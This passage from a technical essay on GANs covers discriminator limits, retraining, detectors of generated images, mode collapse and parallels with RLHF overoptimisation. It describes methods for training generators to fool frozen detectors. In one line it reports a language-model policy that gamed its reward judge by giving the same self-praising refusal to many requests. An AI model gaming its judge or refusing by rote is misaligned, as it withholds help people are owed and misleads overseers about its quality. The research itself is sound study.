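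Arora and colleagues also asked whether this more realistic game has an *equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. A game in which each player must commit to a single choice may not have one, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Arora and colleagues proved that an approximate equilibrium exists if the generator can be a mixture of several networks, whose number grows slightly faster than $p/\varepsilon^2$. Whatever the real data look like, the discriminator can do little better against this mixture than output one half for every input. A discriminator that can only guess is therefore weak evidence that the generator has learned the data.

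In a small test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, training five generators with five discriminators raised the Inception Score from 7.16 for a single pair to 7.72. The score rewards recognisable and varied images, and real images scored 11.24. A single pair with five times as many parameters reached 7.34, so the gain did not come from size alone.

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that increasing the discriminator's capacity, even until it is much larger than the generator, would not be enough either. The paper uses pseudorandom generators, cryptographic functions that stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. A short string has relatively few possible values, so the longer strings cover only a tiny fraction of all possible strings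 of that length.

Chen and colleagues used these functions to build simple generator networks with a fixed number of layers. Their output was far from the target in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Yet no discriminator whose size, depth and steepness grow only polynomially could detect more than a negligible difference. This holds even with unlimited data and even for targets that another network could generate exactly. Exponentially large discriminators would detect the difference but would be too large to train.

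The proof assumes that suitable pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. Under that assumption, a generator could defeat every judge anyone could feasibly build and still be far from the real data. Chen and colleagues also built a generator from one leading candidate and trained ordinary discriminators to separate its output from uniform random data, but the discriminators failed. Because the researchers designed these generators deliberately, their results don't show that GAN training would find similar ones.

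### The discriminator left at the end

Once the generator matches the real data, the optimal discriminator outputs one half everywhere and no longer contains any information about which outputs are better. *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) proved a similar result for a GAN with a different loss, in which the discriminator assigns each input a numerical "energy" instead of a probability. At equilibrium, this energy is also constant almost everywhere.

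A good generator and a robust judge are therefore separate achievements. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, used a quantity from game theory, the duality gap, that tests both:

$$\mathrm{DG}(G, D) = \max_{D'} M(G, D') - \min_{G'} M(G', D)$$

Here $M$ is half of the GAN objective. The first term comes from training a new discriminator $D'$ against the existing generator, which reveals the generator's faults. The second comes from training a new generator $G'$ against the existing discriminator, which reveals how far a generator could exploit that discriminator. At equilibrium the terms are equal, so the gap is zero. With unlimited capacity, the gap is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated data.

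Suppose, in the example with A and B, that the generator has reached the correct 50 per cent but the discriminator still gives the scores it learned at the 90 per cent stage. The first term is −0.69, the best possible value for a generator. The second is −1.20, because a new generator could produce only B and score 0.83 every time. The gap of 0.51 comes entirely from the outdated discriminator. To assess a generator alone, Grnarova and colleagues used only the first term, which depends on a freshly trained discriminator, not the one left over from training.

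An old discriminator can still help correct a generator, but only the one it was comparing with the data. *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* (2020) proved that if the discriminator is optimal, weighting that generator's outputs by $D/(1-D)$ recovers the real data distribution. For the generator that makes 90 per cent A, the weights are 0.56 for A and 5 for B, which restore the correct half-and-half split. Applying the same weights to a generator that was already correct would change its output to 10 per cent A and 90 per cent B.

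In practice, too, a generator can be good even when its discriminator would make a poor general-purpose judge. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained a GAN called BigGAN on ImageNet and cut the best previous Fréchet Inception Distance from 18.65 to 7.4. When they tested their discriminators on real photographs, accuracy was above 98 per cent on the training set but only 50 to 55 per cent, about the same as guessing, on photographs the discriminators had not seen. They concluded that the discriminators had memorised the training set. They considered this consistent with a discriminator's role, which is to give the generator a useful learning signal and not necessarily to generalise.

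Researchers who want a judge they can reuse after training have to design for it. *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation* (2016) notes that a GAN discriminator's output is not guaranteed to be meaningful once training ends, except where the generator and the data still differ. Its method trains a judge to estimate the relative probability of any two inputs, so that the judge stays informative as the generator improves.

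The same issue arises in imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's behaviour. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator to separate the expert's actions from the policy's and rewards the policy for fooling it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that this discriminator is unsuitable as a lasting reward because at its optimum it outputs 0.5 for every situation and action. They built the policy's own probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ into the discriminator:

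$$D(s, a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

If $D$ is one half everywhere, $f$ must equal $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, so the learned $f$ still ranks actions even though the discriminator gives them all the same output. This first version of $f$ mostly rewarded copying the expert and could fail when the environment changed. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward that depends only on the situation and a separate term that absorbs the effects of the training environment. New policies trained on that reward performed at or near the optimum in altered environments. When the environment stayed the same, the method imitated the expert about as well as GAIL.

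## Does retraining remove exploits or move them?

When the current judge can no longer tell the generator's samples from real data, the generator may still have exploits that the judge missed. A better test is to train a held-out judge, a new network that learns to separate the generator's samples from real data, and measure its accuracy on samples it has not seen. If that accuracy is well above 50 per cent, the generator's samples share flaws that the current judge missed.

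Checking an older judge also helps. If a frozen earlier judge no longer detects the samples but a newly trained one does, the generator has lost the flaws that the earlier judge relied on but now has others, so retraining has moved the exploits without removing them. A new judge's failure to detect any flaws is weaker evidence, because the judge may be too small, as were the discriminators that failed against pseudorandom generators.

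### Retraining on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues ran an early version of this test after finding unrecognisable images that classifiers labelled with near-certainty. They added those images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new classifier, and searched again for images that fooled it. In every round, they generated the images using the method in which a small network draws regular patterns.

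On MNIST, the first round of retraining added 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there are of each digit, and each later round added 1,000 more. After 15 rounds, the fooling class made up a quarter of the training data, but the search still found unrecognisable images that the newest classifier labelled as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, and a single round of retraining cut the median confidence that a new search could reach from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. Without that extra weight on the fooling class, retraining did not prevent fooling.

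They suspected that ImageNet retraining worked better because computer-drawn patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. To check, they tested the retrained classifier on 70 recognisable pictures that website visitors had bred with the same kind of pattern-drawing network. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had never seen any like them. It had learned to recognise images drawn by that kind of network, including recognisable ones. The fall to 11.7 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how well retraining would work against searches that make images in some other way.

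Combining judges didn't solve the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues ran the search against the average of three ImageNet classifiers, two of them closely related in design. After 4,000 generations, the search had reached an average confidence of at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

These rounds lacked two protections that GAN training has. Each search ran to completion against a frozen classifier instead of moving in small steps. The search also rewarded only the classifier's confidence, so nothing drew its images towards real digits or photographs, as a GAN's discriminator would.

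### Detectors of GAN images

Even with those protections, finished GANs failed the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained an ordinary image classifier on 720,000 images, half of them real photographs and half generated by ProGAN, a GAN published in 2018. They blurred or compressed some training images at random so that the classifier would not depend on fragile details. They measured average precision, which reflects how consistently a classifier ranks fakes above real images, with 50 for chance and 100 for a perfect ranking. The classifier scored 100 on new ProGAN images, even though the ProGAN generators had trained against their own discriminators.

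The classifier also detected images from generators it had never trained on. It scored 99.6 on StyleGAN, 84.5 on BigGAN, and 99.1 on StyleGAN2, which appeared after Wang and colleagues first wrote up their work. For most generators, its scores had little to do with how good an image looked to a person, so it was probably relying on faint traces of how these networks build images rather than visible mistakes.

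Wang and colleagues attributed such traces to incomplete training, since no GAN of the time reached the equilibrium at which the discriminator can no longer tell generated samples from real ones. Even reaching that equilibrium might not remove the traces, because a discriminator of limited size can certify little about the generator's output.

Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, rebuilt the experiment from scratch and confirmed its main trends, but found that the choice of training generator matters. With two categories of image, a classifier trained on ProGAN averaged 88.3 across the test sets, while one trained on the newer StyleGAN2 averaged 74.6. They suspected that ProGAN has more in common with the other generators in the test, most of which are older than StyleGAN2. They warned that engineers might have to keep updating detectors'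 training data.

A generator can lose these flaws if training penalises them. Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020), in *What makes fake images detectable?*, trained an existing ProGAN further, adding a requirement to fool a frozen classifier. That classifier's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to below 65 per cent. A second classifier, trained on the altered generator's images, recovered the lost accuracy but relied less on backgrounds and more on facial features. Flaws in plain backgrounds were apparently the easiest to hide, while textured regions such as hair remained detectable.

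### Five rounds of generators and classifiers

Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, extended this single step into a chain. Each round had two stages:

1. Train a pool of GANs from random starting weights. The first round is ordinary GAN training. In later rounds, each generator must fool its own discriminator, which trains alongside it, and also frozen classifiers from earlier rounds.
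2. Train classifiers to separate real images from those of several generators in the pool, then test them on generators that they did not train on.

Write $D$ for the discriminator, $C_j$ for a classifier from round $j$, and $\phi$ for the weight on the classifiers. Both networks output the probability that an image is real. Counting rounds from zero, the generator in round $i$ minimises what Pathak and Dufour call the "fool-all" loss:

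$$-\Big[\log D(G(z)) + \phi \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} \log C_j(G(z))\Big]$$

A "memoryless" version keeps only the classifier from the previous round. In both versions the discriminator still pulls the generator towards real data, and the fooling-image rounds had nothing that did this. The held-out classifiers were trained on different generators than the classifier in the loss was.

The smaller of two experiments used DCGAN, a simple early design, on MNIST digits. With a large enough $\phi$, the generator learned to fool the classifier in its loss, but held-out classifiers still detected its digits as fake. Raising $\phi$ further only made the digits worse, until the output collapsed. The generator had apparently exploited errors particular to that one classifier while leaving in the flaws that the others used to detect fakes.

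StyleGAN2, a much stronger design, behaved differently. Pathak and Dufour trained it on 56,000 photographs of faces and set $\phi$ to only 0.001. The second-round generators learned to fool the frozen classifiers early in training, with no loss of image quality. How often they also fooled held-out classifiers depended on the classifiers' architecture. The table gives the average share of generated images that held-out classifiers still detected. All of these classifiers recognised at least 98 per cent of real images as real.

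| Held-out classifier | Generator trained to fool ResNet-50 | Generator trained to fool Inception-v3 | Generator trained to fool MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

A generator that fooled one ResNet-50 fooled the others almost completely, but Inception-v3 classifiers still detected about half of its images. If Pathak and Dufour had tested it only with other ResNet-50s, its flaws would have seemed gone. A held-out judge is therefore a stronger test when its design also differs from the training judge's. The fooling images also transferred less often between architectures. On average, a second ImageNet classifier gave 64 per cent of them the same label as the classifier they were made for if it had the same architecture, and about 19 per cent if it had a different one.

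The MobileNetV2 results varied widely between classifiers. Pathak and Dufour compared ten, and a generator trained to fool any one of a group of six also fooled the other five, which detected at most 22 per cent of its images. But the six detected at least 98 per cent of the images from a generator trained against either of two classifiers outside the group. MobileNetV2 has about a tenth as many parameters as the other designs. Pathak and Dufour suggested that such a small network learns to detect only some of the available flaws, and that different copies learn different ones. Training a generator against several MobileNetV2 classifiers at once made it better at fooling unseen ones.

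They then continued the chain for five rounds, using ResNet-50 classifiers and the fool-all loss. The next table gives detection rates on generators the classifiers had not trained on, along with the Fréchet Inception Distance from real images.

| Round | Detected by new classifiers | Detected by first-round classifiers | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 36.98 |
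| 2 | 99.6% | 2.8% | 36.62 |
| 3 | 95.7% | 3.7% | 36.67 |
| 4 | 93.1% | 4.7% | 36.39 |
| 5 | 85.8% | 5.3% | 36.83 |

In each round after the first, the generators produced images that evaded all the earlier classifiers, but newly trained classifiers still detected most of them. The extra judges changed which flaws the images had but barely changed their measured distance from real images.

The replacement flaws were also largely the same from one generator to the next, since a classifier trained on 15 generators could detect the images of others that had started from different random weights. Pathak and Dufour concluded that when training rules out one set of flaws, StyleGAN2 generators shift together to another, in a fairly predictable order. Detection fell to 85.8 per cent by the last round, which they took as a possible sign that the generators were starting to differ from one another.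 A classifier does worse on new generators if flaws are disappearing, but also if each generator has its own, so the drop is not clear evidence that the flaws were disappearing.

Classifiers from rounds 2 to 5, which were trained only on the latest images, caught less than 1 per cent of the images from ordinary first-round generators. This let old flaws return under the memoryless loss. Generators fooled the previous round's classifier, but the classifier from two rounds back detected them easily, so the generators were switching between two sets of flaws. The fool-all loss prevented that switching by keeping a classifier from every earlier round, but the generators still moved on to new flaws.

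Pathak and Dufour also moved the flaws by fine-tuning a finished first-round generator against a frozen classifier, instead of training a new StyleGAN2, which took about a week on eight graphics processors. Held-out classifiers from the first round soon failed to detect the fine-tuned generator's images, while held-out classifiers from the second round began to detect them.

Every StyleGAN2 generator in the chain had a discriminator that kept learning alongside it, yet these flaws survived. The classifiers had an easier task than the discriminators because they trained on 840,000 images from 15 fixed generators until they stopped improving, whereas a discriminator has to follow a generator that changes after every few updates. This may explain much of the difference, but the experiment did not test it separately.

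### Detectors and the image generators of 2025 and 2026

Most newer image generators are not GANs, and many may never have trained against a discriminator. Testing them can still show whether better-looking images have fewer detectable flaws.

For *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired 126,600 images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026 with as many real images. They tested 15 existing detectors with their released weights. Most scored near 50 per cent accuracy, and several labelled almost every generated image as real. Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 5 per cent of the collection and tested them on the rest. The 2019 detector from Wang and colleagues improved from 52.8 to 84.8 per cent, so most of its errors had come from outdated training data. A new design scored highest, at 88.5 per cent.

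The new design did much worse on images from outside the collection it had trained on, scoring 69.8 per cent on a separate benchmark. Some of its accuracy on the original collection may also come from differences between the sources of the real and generated images. To limit this, Ding and colleagues matched the subjects of the images and resaved every image in the same compressed format.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, found a similar pattern with two recent systems, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. Four detectors that had scored above 90 per cent on older benchmarks scored between 57 and 83 per cent on the new images. A new detector trained on half of the new images reached 95 to 96 per cent on natural scenes and about 88 per cent on documents, tables and web pages. The dataset has only 726 generated images per system, so these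 figures are less precise than those of Ding and colleagues.

In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, to score well with two frozen detectors, and trained a language model to improve its prompts. A third detector, which they left out of the reward, gave the images an average probability of being real of 14.85 per cent before training and 38.35 per cent after. When they asked GPT-5 to choose the more realistic of a generated image and a real photograph, it chose the generated image 12.61 per cent of the time before training and 50.15 per cent after.

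The held-out detector's score also improved, so the generator probably lost some real flaws. But Ye and colleagues did not train a new detector on their finished generator's images, the step that revealed the replacement flaws in StyleGAN2.

Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, used the same kind of competition to improve a detector. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to fool it, with a penalty for changing the images too much, then added the resulting images to the detector's training data and retrained it. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks, which cover many other generators, rose from 63.5 to 78.1 per cent. On five of these benchmarks, training on images made to fool the detector raised accuracy by 13.1 points, compared with 4.6 points for ordinary images made from the same prompts.

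Two further rounds added just 1.3 and 0.7 points. Cao and colleagues concluded that later rounds mostly revisit similar images. They also found that three different detectors steered the generator towards overlapping kinds of image. These findings could mean that exploits run out quickly, contrary to the StyleGAN2 results, but the small gains are also compatible with exploits that keep moving. The benchmarks measure accuracy on images from existing collections, not how easily the generator could fool the retrained detector again.

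### What "realistic" means

People usually call a GAN's images realistic if the images fool both human viewers and the discriminator trained alongside the generator. To be indistinguishable from real images, they would also have to fool any new judge trained on them later. StyleGAN2's faces look real to most untrained viewers, but new classifiers detected 99.3 per cent of them.

The weaker standard is enough for many uses of images, because people do not notice the remaining flaws. It is not enough if the images have to get past a forensic detector, or if another program relies on details that people cannot see.

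## Mode collapse and what the judge can see

Detectors of generated images check images for flaws one at a time. A generator can also fail by making too few kinds of image, even if every image is good. A *mode* is a cluster of similar samples in the real data, such as one of the ten digits in MNIST. Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) describe *mode collapse* as a generator's failure to reproduce the full diversity of modes.

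Mode collapse refers to two patterns. In the first, some modes are permanently missing, so a finished generator makes cats but never dogs. In the second, the generator makes one mode at a time and keeps switching, so it may visit every mode during training without ever covering them all at once. A single snapshot of the generator isn't enough to distinguish the two. The difference matters because switching shows that the discriminator learns to reject each mode in turn, whereas a permanently missing mode may mean that the discriminator never detects the gap.

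### Rotation around a ring

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) showed rotation using real data simple enough to plot. The data were points in a plane, grouped into eight tight clusters spaced evenly around a circle. An ordinary GAN put almost all its samples on one cluster. The discriminator learned to reject that cluster, the generator moved to another, and this repeated without settling. A generator that drew MNIST digits one column of pixels at a time similarly cycled through a series of digit-like blobs.

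The best response to a fixed discriminator is a single output, so Metz and colleagues described every ordinary generator update as a partial collapse towards that output. The rotation is the same as the alternation between A and B described earlier, but with eight choices instead of two.

### A generator that runs ahead of its judge

One explanation for mode collapse, mentioned earlier, is that ordinary generator updates treat the discriminator as fixed instead of allowing for its reply. If this causes the rotation, a generator that takes the reply into account should stop rotating. Metz and colleagues tested this with a method they called unrolling:

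1. Copy the discriminator and give the copy $K$ ordinary training updates against the current generator.
2. Adjust the generator to do well against the updated copy, including the effect that a change in the generator would have had on the copy's updates.
3. Discard the copy and give the real discriminator one ordinary update.

Write $f$ for the GAN objective, $\theta_G$ for the generator's weights and $\theta_D^K$ for the copy's weights after $K$ updates. The generator then follows this gradient:

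$$\frac{df_K}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term. The second measures how the discriminator would react. If the generator moves towards a single point, the copy's later updates lower that point's score, and the second term accounts for this drop in advance.

With ten unrolling steps, the generator trained on the ring quickly spread over all eight clusters and stayed there. Twenty steps also stopped the digit generator from cycling.

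Unrolling trains the generator against a more up-to-date discriminator and also adds a gradient term that accounts for how the discriminator will respond to the generator's changes. Metz and colleagues separated the two effects by removing that term. On the ring, training needed three unrolling steps with or without it, probably because the discriminator was nearly optimal after every generator update. When they made the discriminator lag by updating the generator five times for each discriminator update, training needed five unrolling steps with the term and ten without it. So on this problem an up-to-date discriminator is enough to prevent rotation, and accounting for its response helps most when it lags.

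The number of modes a generator missed depended more on the discriminator's size. Metz and colleagues made a dataset by stacking three random MNIST digits as the red, green and blue layers of one image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They drew 25,600 samples from each generator and counted how many of the combinations appeared at least once.

| Discriminator size relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
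|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

With the smaller discriminator, ten steps of unrolling raised coverage about tenfold, but doubling the discriminator's relative size raised it more. Metz and colleagues had to use small networks to see the problem, because networks of a reasonable size covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. They suggested that unrolling works partly by increasing the discriminator's effective capacity. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of unrolling steps.

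On CIFAR-10 photographs, unrolling made no obvious difference to how the samples looked. To measure variety, Metz and colleagues took real training images and searched for the noise input that came closest to reproducing each one. They compared models with zero, one, five and ten unrolling steps. The ten-step model gave the best match for 61 per cent of images, and the ordinary GAN, which has zero steps, for less than 1 per cent. Looking at samples would not have revealed this difference, and dropping modes can even improve the average sample, because the generator can use all its capacity on the common modes.

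### A judge that forgets

A rotating generator eventually returns to a cluster that the discriminator once learned to reject. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. A discriminator normally trains only on the generator's latest samples, so each stage of the generator is in effect a new task. Nothing in the training preserves performance on the old ones.

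The most direct remedy is replay. As Liang and colleagues recount, an earlier method filled half of each batch of fakes with samples saved from older generators, since a fake remains a fake however old it is. This takes storage and halves the number of current samples in each batch. Their own method keeps no samples. It estimates which of the discriminator's weights mattered most for detecting earlier fakes and penalises changes to them:

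$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i S_i\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\bar\theta_i$ is an average of its past values, $S_i$ is its estimated importance, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Older stages count for less because the penalty could otherwise preserve the discriminator's poor judgements from early in training. Liang and colleagues reported better results on faces, CIFAR-10 and short text captions.

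Forgetting cannot be the whole cause, because the generator in the example with A and B alternates forever even against an optimal discriminator.

Training the discriminator on every sample the generator has ever made would not fix that example either. If the generator makes a full best response each round, it still switches between all A and all B. The accumulated samples approach an even mix, so the discriminator's scores for A and B both approach 0.50, and it barely penalizes a generator that currently makes only one of them. Replay therefore needs small generator steps as much as ordinary training does.

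Keeping old judges is also different from keeping old samples. Metz and colleagues trained the generator on the ring against an average of recent discriminators and saw no gain in stability. They then used five saved discriminators and increased the time between saves. Training became less stable as the gaps grew, until the generator's samples left the plotted area. Their explanation was that each saved discriminator is accurate only where it trained and is no longer updated to correct its errors elsewhere, so the generator exploits those errors. By keeping old classifiers, Pathak and Dufour did stop StyleGAN2 from switching between two sets of flaws, but their generators also had a discriminator that was still training, and it carried far more weight in the loss.

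### A judge that scores one sample at a time

A discriminator that receives one image at a time can detect that the generator makes too many cats only by learning, over many updates, that cats now come more often from the generator than from the data. Some GANs therefore give the discriminator several samples at once. *PacGAN* (2017) uses small groups that are either all real or all generated.

In the example with A and B, suppose that a discriminator trains on fakes from two collapsed generators, one making only A and the other only B. If it sees one output at a time, the fakes are half A and half B, like the real data, so both outputs score 0.50. If it instead sees pairs of outputs from the same source, half the real pairs are mixed, but the collapsed generators never produce a mixed pair. The optimal discriminator then scores a mixed pair 1 and a matching pair 1/3, so a generator that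 makes only A averages 0.33, while one that makes half of each averages 0.67. With this judge, replay does reward variety, and it would even if the judge were frozen, as long as A and B were the only possible outputs.

The gain in practice depends on how the discriminator uses the group. The StyleGAN series gives the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary. Huang and colleagues report that adding this measure to an earlier, low-capacity GAN increased the number of modes it covered on the stacked digits from 857 to only 881.

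R3GAN, the simplified GAN that Huang and colleagues built, changes the loss instead. An ordinary discriminator only has to put real samples on one side of a threshold and fakes on the other. If one threshold separates them all, the generator can lower its loss by moving every fake just past it, possibly to the same place. In the paired loss, each fake competes with a particular real sample. With higher scores meaning more realistic, the discriminator minimises the average of

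$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(D(x) - D(G(z)))}}$$

over pairs of a real sample $x$ and a fake $G(z)$, and the generator tries to increase it. Sun, Fang and Schwing, in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, proved that a class of losses that treat samples separately, including the original GAN loss, has exponentially many bad basins, regions where training can settle on a collapsed generator. The paired loss has none. Their theorem describes the shape of the loss and does not guarantee that gradient descent finds the bottom.

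Huang and colleagues compared the two losses on the stacked digits, using the same small network and the same two penalties to stabilize training. The network covered 693 modes with the ordinary loss and all 1,000 with the paired loss. Because only the loss differed, this is good evidence that treating samples separately contributes to missing modes.

The paired loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models, with the real sample in place of the preferred answer. Reward models do not share the protection, even though they also learn from pairs, because that protection comes from pairing fakes with varied real data while the judge is still learning. The discriminator still gives each sample its own score, so once it is frozen, the paired objective is again linear in the output probabilities, and the generator's best response is again a single top-scoring output.

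### Counting near-duplicates

Digits have known modes that a classifier can count, but faces do not, so *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) estimates variety from repetition. Its test uses the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 possible dates. With $N$ equally likely outputs, duplicates become likely once the sample reaches roughly $\sqrt{N}$.

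They generated a batch of images, used a computer to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. For DCGAN, trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, a batch of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. That implies that the support, the number of effectively different images the model can generate, is below about $400^2 = 160{,}000$. The exact formula for equally likely outputs gives about 115,000. Both figures are smaller than the training set and far smaller than the variety of human faces.

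The duplicated faces were not copies of training photographs, so the generator had not simply memorised its data. A GAN variant that also learns to map images back to noise did better. Its duplicates appeared only in batches of 1,000, which implies a support of about a million distinct images. On CIFAR-10, one of the best GANs of the time produced duplicates within 50 samples for cars and frogs, and within 500 for aeroplanes.

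The test can mislead if a generator makes one image very often but also makes a huge variety of others. Something like this happened with bedrooms, where 43 of 900 samples shared the same corrupted noise pattern. But a generator that overproduces one image also fails to match the data, so the test still detects a real fault.

Arora and Zhang also varied the discriminator's size. The estimated support grew almost in proportion to it before levelling off, which is consistent with the earlier theorem about discriminators of limited capacity. They called this a crude first test, but the result agrees with the experiments on stacked digits.

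### Coverage in later GANs

GANs now cover far more of their data. Huang and colleagues compared models on the stacked digits by how many of the 1,000 combinations each model produced and by the KL divergence from an even spread, which is zero if all the combinations are equally common.

| Model | Modes covered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 99 | 3.40 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.42 |
| PacGAN | 992 | 0.28 |
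| R3GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 |

For photographs, the R3GAN paper used recall, which is roughly the share of real images that resemble something the generator can make. On faces at 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN reached 0.49 and StyleGAN2 0.43. On small ImageNet pictures, R3GAN reached 0.59, a version of BigGAN 0.48, and many diffusion models about 0.63. On CIFAR-10, R3GAN reached 0.57, while a rival with a slightly better Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure, reached only 0.47. A model can therefore score well on that measure even when its images have lost variety.

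Full coverage of the digits does not guarantee full coverage of photographs, where R3GAN still leaves gaps and does slightly worse than diffusion models. These results came from changing the loss, the penalties and the networks together. GANs had retrained the discriminator at every step since 2014, and that had not been enough to prevent mode collapse.

### Loss of variety in RLHF

Language models trained with RLHF also lose variety, but for a different reason. Giving nearly the same answer every time may be optimal under the policy's objective, whereas a GAN that drops a mode has fallen short of its objective.

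The KL-penalty formula given earlier weights each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and a perfect reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer that answer only 52.5 per cent of the time. At $\lambda = 0.02$, the ideal policy gives it over 99 per cent of the time, at odds of $e^{5}$, or about 148 to 1. In general, when the reference probabilities are equal, the policy's odds are the human odds raised to the power $1/\lambda$, which is 50 in this example. The policy would give each answer as often as people prefer it only at $\lambda = 1$.

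A refresh would not change this, because raters who compared the same two answers again would still split 52.5 to 47.5, leaving the reward gap at 0.1. A discriminator lowers an output's score as the output becomes too common, but a rater comparing two answers doesn't know that the policy has given one of them thousands of times. A larger $\lambda$ would preserve more variety, but average reward would improve more slowly.

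This concentration is harmless for a factual question with one best answer, but it does more damage in creative work. The overview *Generative AI mode collapse* describes a severe loss of diversity after RLHF, with outputs that sound alike and models that will not write unrhymed poetry. It reports similar losses after instruction-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers without a reward model. The KL formula therefore cannot explain all of the narrowing that users notice.

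A policy can also lose variety while exploiting the judge, as Liu and colleagues' policy did when it gave the same self-praising refusal to request after request. The judge overrated that bad answer, whereas in the two-answer example both answers are acceptable and the judge makes no error.

### Is mode collapse a case of overoptimisation?

Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether GAN mode collapse is related to overoptimisation in RLHF, in a discussion of an essay on AI risk by Barak and Edelman. One argued that whenever one model learns to judge while another learns to satisfy it, the two can settle together on outputs that people would consider bad. The commenter gave the example of overoptimisation in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained with RLHF. A co-author of the 2022 overoptimisation study replied that mode collapse seemed largely unrelated, because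 the study's reward model had trained only on the original policy's samples, while a discriminator constantly receives new data, which should reduce overoptimisation.

The reply is right that the causes differ. The harm that Gao and colleagues measured comes from a reward model's errors, but mode collapse can occur without them. A generator can alternate between A and B even when its discriminator is optimal after every round, and a policy can concentrate on one of two good answers even under a perfect reward model. More accurate scores for individual outputs would help with overoptimisation but would not fix either of these cases.

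The first commenter is right that mode collapse and exploitation of the judge share a mechanism. In both, a model optimises against a score that is reliable only for small changes to its current outputs. With Metz and colleagues' delayed discriminators, making the judges older caused the generator to move to points far from any real data instead of rotating among real clusters. A GAN can therefore go from mode collapse to exploiting its judge as the judge goes out of date.

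Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether quality is a property of each sample or of the whole set of outputs. If it is a property of each sample, a generator that produces the same perfect cat every time has lost no quality. GAN theory treats it as a property of the set, so a score for single samples measures only part of it, and raising that score can make the set worse. By that standard, mode collapse fits the definition of overoptimisation.

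Another commenter doubted that larger GANs still had the problem and wanted evidence that scaling up would not solve it. The results on discriminator size partly support that view. But BigGAN, a large model by 2018 standards, still had much lower recall on ImageNet than diffusion models.

The distinction affects what an engineer should do about a policy whose answers have become repetitive. New labels on the policy's outputs can lower the repeated answer's score if people rate it badly, but will confirm the score if people like it. In that case, the engineer would have to restore variety by weakening the optimisation or using a reward that compares each answer with the others the policy gives.

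## Training instability and the pace of retraining

In theory, co-adaptation has an equilibrium in which the generator reproduces the real data and the discriminator does no better than chance, but training may never reach it. A discriminator that scores the generator's current samples correctly can still push the generator past the real data, and one that has trained too far ahead of the generator gives it almost nothing to learn from.

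### A GAN with two parameters

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies a GAN with only two parameters, called the Dirac-GAN. Every real sample is the number 0. The generator always outputs one number, $\theta$, and the discriminator gives an input $x$ the score $\psi x$. If higher scores mean more realistic, the generator changes $\theta$ to raise $\psi\theta$, and the discriminator changes $\psi$ to lower it. (The paper uses the opposite sign, which only reverses the direction of the motion.) The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where the generator outputs the real value and the discriminator gives every input the same score.

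With the simplest loss, $f(t) = t$, and infinitely small steps, the two parameters move as follows:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \psi \qquad\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\theta$$

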